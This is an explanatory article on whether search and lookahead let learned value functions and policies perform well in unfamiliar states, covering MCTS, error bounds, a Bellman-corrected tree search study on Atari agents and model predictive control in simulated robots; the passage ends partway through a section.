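# Can search make learned policies and value functions work in unfamiliar states?

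## How search uses a learned value function, and why it might help in unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. After training, the program can immediately take the action that its training has made most likely, or it can search first. Search, also called planning or lookahead, means following several sequences of actions forward and evaluating the situations they lead to before acting. Chess programs search, as do some robots and some systems built on language models. Hardly any of them can follow every sequence to the end of the task, so at some point they rely on a learned estimate of how good a situation is. That estimate tends to be accurate in situations like those in the training data, and many researchers have hoped that search can make it useful in much less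 familiar ones.

### States, values and models

A state is a complete situation in which the program must decide what to do, such as a chess position, the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, or a half-finished proof. A policy is a learned rule that assigns a probability to each action available in a state. A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. Researchers usually write the second kind as Q(s,a).

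"How well things will go" means the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for 0.35 if γ is 0.9 and for 0.90 if γ is 0.99. In board games, the value is the expected result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The true value of a state also depends on who makes the later decisions, and the theory discussed below assumes the best possible decisions. The value error is the difference between the estimated value and the true value.

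A neural network learns its values from the states that occur in training, and training does not directly constrain its output for other states. States of a kind that was rare or absent in training are called out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. The hope about search concerns value functions that are general, meaning that they give usable estimates for many kinds of state. In reinforcement learning, "general value function" also has a narrower technical meaning, due to Richard Sutton and colleagues (a prediction of any chosen signal, not only of reward), but this section does not use the term that way.

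Search also needs a model to predict the state that follows an action. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's model is exact: during search, it uses the rules of the game to generate the next position, recognise the end of a game and score it. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn a model. One part of MuZero's network turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward, and a third gives a policy and a value for any internal state (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The standard version is trained only on rewards, values and policies, not to predict what the next screen or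 board will look like. A learned model can fail in the same unfamiliar states as the value function, whereas the rules of chess are correct in every position.

### Fixed-depth lookahead

The simplest form of search examines every sequence of d actions. For each sequence the program adds up the discounted rewards along the way, and then adds the learned value of the leaf, the state where the sequence stops. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks at the new state and starts again. In the notation of Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, the score of a first action a in state s is

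Q_d(s,a) = max [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_(d−1) + γ^d·Q(s_d, a_d) ],

where the maximum runs over all the later actions. Every term but the last comes from the model. Only the last is a learned guess, and its weight γ^d falls as the search gets deeper.

The weight of the value estimate may fall slowly with depth, however. With γ at 0.99, ten steps of lookahead reduce it by less than a tenth, and with four actions per step the search already has more than a million leaves. Choosing the highest of a million noisy estimates also biases the result upward, which matters a great deal in Atari games.

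Robots have continuous actions, so a program cannot list every action sequence. In model predictive control, the program instead optimises a sequence over a short horizon, applies the first action and then replans. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this is nearly the same architecture as AlphaZero's, which optimises over a limited horizon and uses a learned evaluation at the end of it.

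### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of states one leaf at a time and explores mainly the actions that look promising so far. In AlphaZero, a single trained network outputs both a prior probability P(s,a) for each move and a value for the position. One pass through the tree, called a visit, goes as follows.

1. The program starts at the root, which is the current state, and moves down the tree. At each state it takes the action with the highest score under the selection rule given below, until it comes to an action that it has not yet tried.
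2. The model supplies the state to which that action leads, and the program adds this state to the tree as a new leaf.
3. The network gives the leaf a value, and gives each of the leaf's own actions a prior. If the game has ended there, AlphaZero uses the actual result in place of the network's value.
4. The program carries the value back up to the root. For every action along the path it raises the visit count by one and updates the average value. In a game for two players the sign flips at each level, since a good position for one side is a bad one for the other.

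The usual selection rule goes by the name of PUCT. It picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the average value found so far in the search below action a, N(s) counts the visits to state s, N(s,a) counts the visits to action a from that state, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The first term favours actions with high average values. The second favours actions with a high prior and few visits, and shrinks for each action as its visits increase.

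A move with a low prior can go untried for most of a search. Suppose a state has two moves, c is 1, an untried move starts with Q = 0, and the favoured move keeps an average value of 0.1. If the other move has a prior of 5%, search first tries it after 30 visits. If its prior is 0.5%, search first tries it after about 745 visits. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training, so under these conditions a winning move with a 0.5% prior would hardly have entered the search. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the root, which gives neglected moves some chance. An error in the policy can therefore make search miss a good move, even if the value function would have rated that move highly as soon as search tried it.

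When the search reaches its visit limit, the program plays the move with the most visits or, during training, picks a move with probability proportional to its visit count. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes the resulting training loop. The visit counts form an improved policy, which the network learns to imitate, and the final result of each game becomes the value target for every position in it. Search is therefore used both to train the network and to choose moves after training, but only the second use can help in a state that training never covered.

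An older way to evaluate a leaf is to play on from it to the end and record who wins. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes the learned value as a substitute when playing to the end takes too much computation. This substitution makes deep search practical, but it also introduces value errors into the tree.

Silver and colleagues suggest why errors in the learned value function might do little harm. Conventional chess programs compute a minimax value, in which each side takes its best option at every level, so one badly wrong evaluation can reach the root. MCTS averages the evaluations of positions below a move, so errors tend to cancel. This is a plausible explanation of AlphaZero's strength, but they offered it as a possibility and did not test it separately. Cancelling also requires the errors to differ from leaf to leaf. If the network overrates all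 the positions in a region of the tree for the same reason, averaging will not remove the error.

More visits generally lead to better moves, at least in familiar settings. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaZero-style agents on games including Pac-Man, Tetris and the board game Hex, and found that they played better with more visits. More visits also lengthened the delay before each action, which is a disadvantage if the ghosts in Pac-Man keep moving while the program searches.

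### Best-first search with a heuristic

Planning puzzles usually have a definite goal and no opponent, and researchers tend to search them differently. In planning, a heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance or cost to the goal, takes the place of the value function. Best-first search keeps a list of the states it has generated but not yet explored. At each step it removes the state with the best heuristic estimate, generates its successors, scores them and adds them to the list. If the new states on a branch score worse than a state elsewhere on the list, the search moves to that state. A* adds the cost of reaching a state to the heuristic estimate, so that it looks for low-cost solutions and not just any solution.

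*Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues, 2021) uses learned components within this classical scheme. A network proposes subgoals, which are states several moves ahead that should be reachable and closer to the solution. Best-first search chooses among these subgoals instead of among single moves. The paper applies this method to the Rubik's Cube, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares) and INT, a benchmark of inequalities to prove.

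A program that looks a few steps ahead and then acts may commit to a bad action because of one wrong estimate. A puzzle solver can wait to act until it has a complete solution, which it can confirm with an exact check that uses no learned estimate, such as whether all the boxes are on their squares or whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. If the model is also exact, a bad heuristic cannot make the solver accept a failure as a solution, but it can send the search to so many useless states that time or memory runs out.

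### Why researchers expect search to help

Hamrick and colleagues note that people often cite model-based reasoning as a source of generalisation. Their version of this idea is the hypothesis that planning with a good model can improve performance in new settings without further training. Subgoal Search goes a little further, speculating in its discussion of INT problems longer than those in training that search "is a computational mechanism, which delivers OOD" (out-of-distribution generalisation).

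Beren Millidge puts this intuition in general terms in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. He distinguishes two ways to find a good answer. A direct optimiser, such as MCTS, works out a solution afresh for each problem. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved problems to map a new problem straight to an answer. The learning takes a lot of compute, but each new answer then takes little. Millidge did not invent the term, and *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* defines such methods as learning to predict solutions by exploiting the structure that similar problems share. Policy networks and value networks are both amortised in this sense.

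In unfamiliar states, an amortised agent depends entirely on how well its network generalises, and Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly cannot generalise arbitrarily far from their training data. A direct optimiser doesn't depend on this generalisation, so MCTS, given the rules of chess and a vast amount of computing power, could play any position well, even if nothing like it had occurred before.

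That last example assumes a search with no learned parts and practically unlimited computation, and no chess-playing system works that way. Millidge says that practical planners are nearly always hybrids, which use a learned policy to choose where to begin and a learned value to cut off the search at a node. He also says that planning has struggled with very many possible actions, chance events and hidden information. A hybrid has the direct optimiser's independence from training only for the part of the future it searches. At the leaves it relies on its learned value, so there it is an amortised system again. The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation therefore gives a reason to hope that search will help, but it does not settle how much help to expect from a search of realistic size.

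Bertsekas's mathematical argument starts from how AlphaZero plays. Its trained network can select a move instantly without search, but it plays far worse that way than with search. Bertsekas attributes the gap to long lookahead, which he says corrects for the network's inevitable imperfections, and he considers offline training secondary.

The explanation rests on the Bellman equation, in which the best achievable cost from a state equals the immediate cost of the best action plus the (discounted) best achievable cost from the next state. Solving this equation solves the problem. Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, starts from a guess, replaces the curve with its tangent at that point, and solves the simpler tangent equation. Bertsekas shows that the cost of the policy produced by one-step lookahead is the result of a single Newton step from the learned value function. Because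 Newton's method converges very fast near the solution, a moderate error in the learned values leaves only a small loss in performance. Lookahead narrows the gap between the policy's performance and the best possible performance, but it doesn't correct the learned values themselves.

Bertsekas illustrates the point with a system whose state is a single number x and whose next state is ax + bu, where u is the control. The cost at each step is qx² + ru², and the lowest achievable total cost has the form K*x². With a = 2 and b = q = r = 1, his formulas give K* ≈ 4.24. Suppose training produced an estimate of 6 for K*, which is 42% too high. One-step lookahead then yields a policy with a true cost of about 4.29x², only 1.2% above the optimum. If training instead produced 0.5, the estimate would so understate the future cost of a large x that the one-step policy would apply too little control.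 x would then grow without limit, and the total cost would be infinite. Two-step lookahead from the same estimate brings the cost down to about 4.63x². In the general pattern that Bertsekas describes, the Newton step works only if the starting estimate lies within a certain region, and longer lookahead enlarges that region.

It is unclear how far this carries over to unfamiliar states. In the illustration, a single number determines the value of every state, so the value function cannot be accurate in some states and far off in others, as a neural network's might be. Bertsekas maintains that the Newton interpretation holds for arbitrary state spaces, but the closeness it requires applies to the whole value function. He also warns that his stability analysis may not be meaningful for games. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, a long enough lookahead is optimal however large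 the value function's error, but the required lookahead may be too long to compute in practice.

### What lookahead guarantees

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a theorem that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. If the learned value is wrong by at most ε in every state, a program that looks one step ahead with an exact model loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) compared with perfect decisions, where γ is the discount factor. At a given decision, the learned value may be ε too high for the state that the chosen action leads to and ε too low for the state that the best action leads to, so the loss after discounting is at most 2γε. The same can happen at every later decision, and adding up the discounted losses gives the factor 1/(1−γ).

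Deeper search reduces the error before it reaches the decision. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out why. Looking h steps ahead selects the same action as looking one step ahead with an improved value function, in which h−1 rounds of backup have replaced the value of each state by the best available reward plus discounted next value. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ at most. The remaining error is therefore at most γ^(h−1)·ε, and putting this into the one-step result gives

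loss ≤ 2γ^h · ε / (1−γ).

| Depth of lookahead (h) | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18ε | 198ε |
| 10 | about 7ε | about 181ε |
| 50 | about 0.1ε | about 121ε |

With γ at 0.9, ten steps cut the worst case by more than half. With γ at 0.99, which suits tasks where rewards come late, ten steps barely reduce it. It takes about 240 steps to bring it down to 18ε, which is where the worst case starts when γ is 0.9.

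The one-step bound, which the *Survey* calls "pessimistic but finite", can be too loose to be informative. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. A value error of 1, a hundredth of that range, gives a bound of 198 at one step and 181 at ten. Both bounds exceed the largest possible loss, so they don't rule out even the worst policy.

The bound gives no assurance in unfamiliar states because ε is the worst error over all states, not the average error or the error on training states. If the network overrates one strange state by 40, ε is at least 40, even if every other estimate is perfect. ε is also usually unknown, since no one can measure the error in states that no one has collected. Search may still succeed, because only errors at the leaves it reaches can affect a decision, and actual losses may be far below the worst case. Much therefore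 depends on which leaves the search reaches.

The analysis so far assumes an exact model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends it to a learned model. For a lookahead of H steps, its bound is 2/(1−γ^H) times the sum of a term for model error, a term for failing to find the best sequence, and γ^H·ε for the value error. (The factor in front differs from the one used above, so the sizes of the two bounds can't be compared directly.) The value term falls with depth, while the model term tends to grow because a longer predicted sequence has more chances to go wrong. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives the model term in full. For example, with γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, values up to 100, a value error of 1, and a model that misplaces 1% of the probability of the next state, the model term and the value term are both 0.99 at one step. At ten steps, the value term falls to 0.90 and the model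 term rises to about 9.5. These are again worst cases, but they show how deeper search with a learned model can add more model error than it removes in value error.

### Four ways in which a state becomes unfamiliar

The phrase "out-of-distribution" covers several situations, and they leave search with different things to rely on.

Search can itself reach unfamiliar states, even when the task hasn't changed and the model is exact. Late in training, a policy mostly repeats its preferred actions, so the value function is trained mainly on what follows them. Fixed-depth lookahead also tries all the other actions. Hallak and colleagues observe that this generates states that were rarely visited in training and where the value estimates are poor.

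An opponent can force a program into unfamiliar positions. A program trained by self-play learns from the positions that it and its earlier versions steer towards, and *Reinforcement Learning* mentions overfitting to the current version of oneself as a risk. Another player may have different habits, or may deliberately look for positions that the program misjudges. The search can still rely on the rules of the game in these positions, but it also uses the program's own priors to anticipate the opponent's replies, so it may visit an unusual reply very few times before the opponent plays it.

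The environment can change after training. Hamrick and colleagues, for example, placed agents trained on one set of mazes in new mazes, some drawn from the same distribution and some from a different one. If the program has a simulator of the new environment, search can at least predict the consequences of actions correctly. But a learned model may be out of date, along with the value function. Bertsekas lists coping with changing conditions as an advantage of replanning, provided the system keeps re-estimating its model.

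Finally, the problem can grow, as with a bigger puzzle, more boxes, or a longer proof. This is not always clearly distinct from a change in the environment. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) tested Sokoban solvers both on boards with a very different layout and on boards that were much harder, and counted both as out-of-distribution. Growth alone doesn't change the rules or the exact check, but it makes the path to the goal longer, and the number of possible sequences rises exponentially with that length. The search therefore has to rely on its heuristic for longer, at distances from the goal that never appeared in the training problems.

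## Atari agents given a perfect simulator

Hallak and colleagues at NVIDIA studied the unfamiliar states that search itself reaches. They took agents already trained on Atari games, a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, and let them look ahead with an exact simulator of the game, without changing the learned values. The simulator made no prediction errors, so when scores fell, the cause had to be the learned values or how the search used them.

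### Lookahead without retraining

The agents used Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN agent trains a neural network to estimate Q(s,a) for each joystick action from the last few screens, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The tested agents had trained on 50 million frames and scored above human level. The simulator was CuLE, an Atari emulator that runs many copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. Atari games are close to deterministic, and the only randomness in these tests was the number of idle moves at the start of a game.

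The search was exhaustive lookahead to a fixed depth of at most four actions. Each action lasted four frames, so even depth 4 covered only 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second of play. Often nothing decisive happens in that time, and the leaf values then determine which action is chosen.

Even a tree of depth 4 has 256 leaves in a game with 4 actions and 104,976 in a game with 18. To make the search practical, Hallak and colleagues wrote a program that advances all the states at a given depth at once, which cut the running time about a hundredfold.

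Adding search to a finished agent lowered its scores in many games and at many search depths, sometimes to those of random play. The drop was worst at depth 1, and the most affected game was Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. There were good reasons to expect higher scores. Search of unlimited depth plays perfectly, and lookahead could partly make up for a network that may be unable to represent the true values exactly. Improving an agent without retraining it would also be useful, since many users lack the computing power to train one.

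### Why search rejected the right move in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Hallak and colleagues show a frame in which the ball is falling and the best action is "Left". The agent gives "Left" the highest Q-value in this frame, so it chooses correctly without search. Depth-1 search simulates each of the four actions and compares the network's values for the four resulting frames. The values after "Left" are the lowest, and the search picks "Right".

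The low values after "Left" are reasonable, because the agent is about to lose the game. The values after the other three actions are too high. Late in training, the agent mostly moved left in such situations, so the network had seldom encountered the frames that follow any other action, and its estimates for those frames drifted towards a higher average.

Without search, the agent compares four actions within one familiar frame. With search, it compares the four frames those actions lead to, three of which are unfamiliar. The simulator predicts all four frames correctly, but this does not help if the network misjudges the unfamiliar ones. These errors can also affect the real game. Once the program has moved right, its next decision starts from a state the agent's own play would rarely have produced, where even the values at the root may be unreliable.

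Two measurements suggest that the Breakout frame was not an isolated case. The first is the Bellman error, the gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and a second estimate, made by simulating the action and adding its reward to the discounted best value in the next state. Over 200 episodes, the average Bellman error for other actions was 1.5 times as large as for the agent's own choices in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

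The second measurement is how often the agent and depth-1 search chose the same action. They agreed in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Random choices would have agreed more often, 25% of the time with Breakout's 4 actions and about 5.6% with Frostbite's 18. With equally and independently noisy estimates, search should have agreed with a well-trained agent more often than chance, so something was biasing the comparison against the agent's preferred action.

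### How picking the highest estimate creates a bias

Even when value estimates are unbiased, the highest of them can be too high on average. Suppose that two actions are both worth 0, and that the estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, and −1 only when both are too low, so its average is 0.5. In general, the highest of several unbiased estimates is never below any single estimate, so its average is at least as large as the highest true value. Its average is strictly larger whenever errors can change which estimate is highest. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) traces this overestimation by maximising back to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993 and Van Hasselt in 2010.

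The size of the bias depends on how many estimates there are and how noisy they are. If n independent errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, all of them lie below x with probability Φ(x/σ)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the highest error is then σ·m(n), with

m(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all x. This gives 0 for one estimate, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.63 for twelve and 2.51 for a hundred. The bias therefore grows slowly with the number of estimates, but in direct proportion to the noise.

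Both factors make the search less likely to choose the agent's preferred action. In a game with 4 actions, a search of depth 2 has 16 leaves, with 4 below the preferred action and 12 below the other three. Suppose the noise (the standard deviation of the error) is 0.5 at the familiar leaves and 1 at the unfamiliar ones. Assume also that the preferred action is truly worth 1 and each of the others 0, with no discounting and no rewards before the leaves.

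| | Preferred action | Other three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 4 | 12 |
| True value | 1 | 0 |
| Noise at each leaf | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected upward bias | 0.51 | 1.63 |
| Average of the highest estimate | 1.51 | 1.63 |

On average, the best of the other actions now looks slightly better than the preferred action, despite the preferred action's true advantage of 1. Individual decisions vary around these averages, and search picks a wrong action about 55% of the time. With noise of 0.5 everywhere, the averages would be 1.51 and 0.81, so the preferred action would keep most of its lead. The extra noise in unfamiliar states therefore does more harm here than the larger number of leaves.

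The number of actions helps to explain why performance suffered so much in Frostbite. At depth 1, the preferred action has a single leaf, so its estimate has no upward bias. It is compared with the highest estimate among the other actions, which is biased upward by 0.85 times the noise in Breakout, with 3 other actions, and by 1.79 times the noise in Frostbite, with 17.

It is less clear that this bias explains why depth 1 was the worst depth. In the worked example, the bias against the preferred action rises from 0.85 at depth 1 to 1.11 at depth 2. Hallak and colleagues point to two effects that favour deeper search. More of the total comes from exact rewards and less from the discounted leaf value, and the highest of many estimates fluctuates less than the highest of a few. Discounting contributes little to the first effect, because it reduces the leaf value by only about 4% over four steps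 if γ is 0.99.

The calculation also applies to a search that passes the highest leaf value up to the root. MCTS averages the values below an action and rarely visits actions with a low prior, so the same learned values might do less harm in MCTS. The Atari experiment did not test this.

### What the analysis assumes

The mathematical analysis by Hallak and colleagues uses the same model as the worked example. Errors at the leaves follow a normal distribution around the true value. Their standard deviation depends only on whether the first action was the agent's own choice, and is larger if it was not. The rewards and true values depend only on the starting state and on whether the first action was the agent's choice. The proof also treats the errors at different leaves as independent. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to approximate the two biases. For the worked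 example, its formula gives 0.53 and 1.66, close to the exact 0.51 and 1.63.

Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. At depth 2, all the leaves are eight frames from the same starting point and many of their screens are nearly identical. A single network evaluates them all, so its errors will often be similar. If the errors at the 12 unfamiliar leaves were identical, taking the highest estimate would add no bias, because there would in effect be only one estimate. But a shared error could still be large and positive, which would make all 12 leaves look too good, and changing the number of leaves would not affect this.

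The assumption that errors are unbiased also fits poorly with the Breakout frame. Hallak and colleagues justify it by noting that training penalises errors in both directions equally. Yet they also say that the values after the neglected actions were too high because they regressed towards a higher average. That error is systematic and would be there even if the search never took a maximum. The experiment shows that unfamiliar leaves harmed the search, but not how much of the harm came from maximising over noise and how much from estimates that were already too high.

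The rule that divides familiar from unfamiliar leaves is also crude. A leaf counts as familiar if the agent's preferred action comes first, even if three odd actions follow, and as unfamiliar if an odd action comes first, even if the agent then plays normally. In many games, one odd action lasting four frames would make little difference. The analysis also counts one estimate per leaf, although the program takes a further maximum over the Q-values of the leaf's actions.

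Finally, the analysis assumes that rewards within the tree do not help distinguish one sequence from another, which Hallak and colleagues describe as the worst case. This assumption leaves out the main benefit of an exact simulator, which is that search can find a reward or a fatal mistake a few steps ahead, whatever the network estimates.

### Penalising unfamiliar branches

If the bias is predictable, the program can subtract it. Hallak and colleagues' method, Bellman-Corrected Tree Search (BCTS), leaves the score of the agent's preferred action unchanged and subtracts γ^d times the difference between the two biases from the score of every other action. In the worked example, the deduction is 1.11, which lowers the average for the other actions from 1.63 to 0.51 and restores the true advantage of 1. Search then picks a wrong action only about 7% of the time. It can still choose another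 action, but only if that action's score before the deduction exceeds the preferred action's by more than noise would be expected to produce.

To calculate the deduction, the program needs to know how noisy the values are, and it cannot observe the true values. It has two estimates for each action at the root, however: the network's direct estimate and the one obtained by looking a step ahead. BCTS treats these as two samples of the same quantity. The sample variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference, and here the difference is the Bellman error δ, so the estimated noise is δ/√2. BCTS uses the Bellman error of the preferred action, δ_o, for familiar leaves and the average over the other actions, δ_e, for unfamiliar ones. For A actions and depth d, the deduction before discounting is approximately

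√(log A) · (δ_e·√d − δ_o·√(d−1)) − (δ_e − δ_o)/√8.

The search has already produced everything in this formula, so the correction needs no further simulation or training.

The Bellman error is a questionable measure of noise, though, because two wrong estimates can agree. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which γ is 0.99 and every value is 1 too high, so the Bellman error is only 0.01. If the values are instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1, although the value errors are just as large. The paper also shows that, with this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In its experiments on standard benchmarks, networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a low Bellman error but larger value errors than networks trained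 by another method.

The problem Fujimoto and colleagues describe also affects BCTS's noise estimate, although they did not study BCTS. If the network overestimates the value of an unfamiliar action and of the state it leads to by similar amounts, the two estimates agree, and BCTS deducts too little from the action's score. Both the theory behind BCTS and its way of measuring noise therefore work best when errors are independent.

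Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the deduction by a constant, and tried several values to improve performance. The constant can correct noise estimates that are all too small or too large by the same factor, but not errors that go undetected in only some states. A constant of zero gives ordinary search, while a very large one makes the program always follow the original agent. A well-chosen constant should therefore avoid the worst failures almost automatically. Scores well above those of both the agent and ordinary search are stronger evidence that the lookahead helps than avoiding those failures is.

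Across the games tested, BCTS's median score over 200 episodes rose steadily with depth. It was already higher than the Rainbow agent's at depth 1 and more than twice as high at depth 4. In BeamRider, a shooting game, it was about five times as high. The network and simulator were the same as before, so the original agents had left a lot of useful information unused, and ordinary search had failed to extract it because it relied on the wrong leaves.

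BCTS beat ordinary search at every depth in all the games except Asteroids, where ordinary search was just as good. Bias and noise specific to the game might explain this exception, but Hallak and colleagues leave the effect of a game's dynamics on search to future research. The Asteroids result shows that unfamiliar leaves do not always ruin an uncorrected search.

BCTS gets its results by avoiding unfamiliar states unless the evidence for entering them is strong, which keeps the agent closer to situations where its network is reliable. Its correction does not make the values of unfamiliar states more accurate. This works well when the agent already plays competently and can stay in familiar states. An agent that starts in an unfamiliar state cannot rely on this, because its preferred action may be as poorly informed as the others.

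### Agents trained with search from the start

Hallak and colleagues also trained new DQN agents that used exhaustive search to choose every action during training. They used ordinary search, without the BCTS deduction, reasoning that these agents do not suffer from the mismatch. When search leads an agent to an overrated state during training, the worse-than-predicted outcome enters the training data, whereas an agent given search only after training never gets this feedback.

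Each training run lasted two days on the same hardware. The table gives average scores over 200 test episodes. It also includes published scores for DQN and Rainbow after a similar number of iterations to the run of DQN without search.

| Game | DQN | Rainbow | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 1,594 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 327 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
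| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 3,600 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 2,162 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 641,235 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

Scores were higher at depth 4 than at depth 1 in all five games, even though the depth-4 agents trained on only about 1 million frames in two days, compared with about 30 million without search. Scores did not rise with every increase in depth. They dipped at depth 3 in Breakout and fell from depth 3 to depth 4 in Video Pinball, although Hallak and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic.

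The smooth rise in Ms. Pac-Man also depends on the table showing, for depths 2 to 4, whichever of two training rules scored higher. Under the usual rule, the agent learns from the next recorded state. Under the other, it learns from the value that the search calculated. With the usual rule alone, the Ms. Pac-Man score drops from 3,498 at depth 3 to 2,748 at depth 4. The comparison with DQN and Rainbow also somewhat favors search, because neither agent had access to a simulator when choosing actions.

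Training with search may only help if the values match the search that will use them. In *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead*, Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues (2022) trained Atari agents that searched to different depths in different states. They report that the agent failed to converge with a single value network, because the network mixed the values of different policies. They solved this by learning a separate set of Q-values for each depth while sharing the early layers of the network. The resulting agents beat every fixed depth from 0 to 3 in two of the four games shown, and matched the best fixed depth in the other two. This suggests that changing the search depth can create a mismatch that training has to address, even when the game stays the same and the simulator is exact.

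Several of the same researchers later built search into training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values (*SoftTreeMax*; Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2023). Their policy scores each action by the rewards in the tree below it and a network's scores at the leaves, and every training step adjusts the network through all of those leaves. They pruned the tree to keep it narrow and searched up to depth 8. Their agents outscored ordinary PPO in every game tested, by up to five times. Dalal and colleagues attribute the gain to less noisy training updates, so it is not direct evidence about value errors. But unlike the Rainbow agents' networks, their network was trained at the leaves used in the search.

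These follow-up studies come from overlapping groups of authors, and neither repeats the test of adding search to an already trained agent. NVIDIA has released the BCTS code with search depth as an option, so others can run that test. The closest independent support comes from Chang and colleagues at Meta and McGill University, who studied agents with learned models. They also found that search can reduce performance by selecting actions whose values are overestimated, and they counter this by taking the minimum over several value functions.

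## Simulated robots that plan with a learned model

The Atari agents had a perfect simulator, but most robots have to predict the results of their actions with a learned model. Chang and colleagues studied why planning with such a model fails in simulated robots, including humanoids, dogs and two-legged walkers. They concluded that overestimated values were a bigger obstacle than the small prediction errors that accumulate from step to step, which researchers usually blame. The robots faced the same tasks in training and testing, but the value function had to evaluate unfamiliar actions, which the robot had rarely or never carried out.

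### How model predictive control chooses an action

Chang and colleagues used the version of model predictive control in TD-MPC2, a leading planning method from 2024. Its learned model, like MuZero's, predicts internal states instead of raw observations. Before each action, the program goes through these steps.

1. It converts the current observation into an internal state.
2. It draws 512 sequences of three actions. The learned policy supplies 24 of them, with a little noise, and the other 488 come from a normal distribution centred on what remains of the previous plan.
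3. It unrolls the model along each sequence, predicting the next state and the reward at each of the three steps.
4. It gives each sequence the score r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³·Q(s₃, π(s₃)). The last term is the learned value of the action that the policy π would take in the final predicted state.
5. It keeps the 64 sequences with the highest scores and refits the normal distribution to them, giving the best ones the most weight. It then draws new random sequences and scores them, for six rounds in all.
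6. It picks one of the last 64 sequences, favouring high scores, and carries out only its first action.

The program scores almost 3,000 sequences for every action it takes. Because it favours the highest scores, it can overestimate values through maximising, as the Atari agents did. Three steps of discounting barely reduce the weight of the value estimate.

### Why the program looks only three steps ahead

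A longer horizon would make the program depend less on its value function but make good action sequences harder to find. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with an absorbing chain, a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action traps it in a dead end. Only the last state gives a reward.

Suppose a program samples sequences of n actions uniformly at random. It has a perfect model and knows the true value of the state in which each sequence ends. The dead end is worth nothing, so a sequence scores above zero only if every action in it is the right one. With A actions to choose from, a single sequence has a 1 in Aⁿ chance of this. The chance that at least one of m sequences succeeds is

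1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m.

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, the chance of finding the best sequence is practically 1 at horizon 1, about 0.63 at horizon 3, less than 0.1 at horizon 4 and 10⁻⁷ at horizon 10. Looking further ahead therefore makes the decision worse in this example. The model and the values are perfect, so the whole loss comes from failing to find the best sequence.

The example concerns unguided sampling, which uses the values only at the end of each sequence. A tree search that evaluated every state it reached would identify the right action at each step, and would need only about 100 evaluations to get ten steps along the chain. Sampling from a good policy also helps. If the policy picks the right action 90% of the time, a ten-step sequence succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and 24 sequences will almost certainly include one that works. If it is right only half the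 time, 24 sequences include a success in about 2% of cases. Policy-guided sampling therefore works only where the policy is good, which is hard to count on in an unfamiliar state. Refining the samples over several rounds would not help, because all the failed sequences score zero and so give no information about how to find a better one.

### The same search in two agents

TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, a method published in 2025, have similar networks and training objectives. Both learn a policy and a value function, and learn to predict next states and rewards. TD-MPC2 searches with these predictions, while MR.Q acts directly from its policy. MR.Q makes predictions only during training, because learning to predict gives its networks a more useful internal description of the state.

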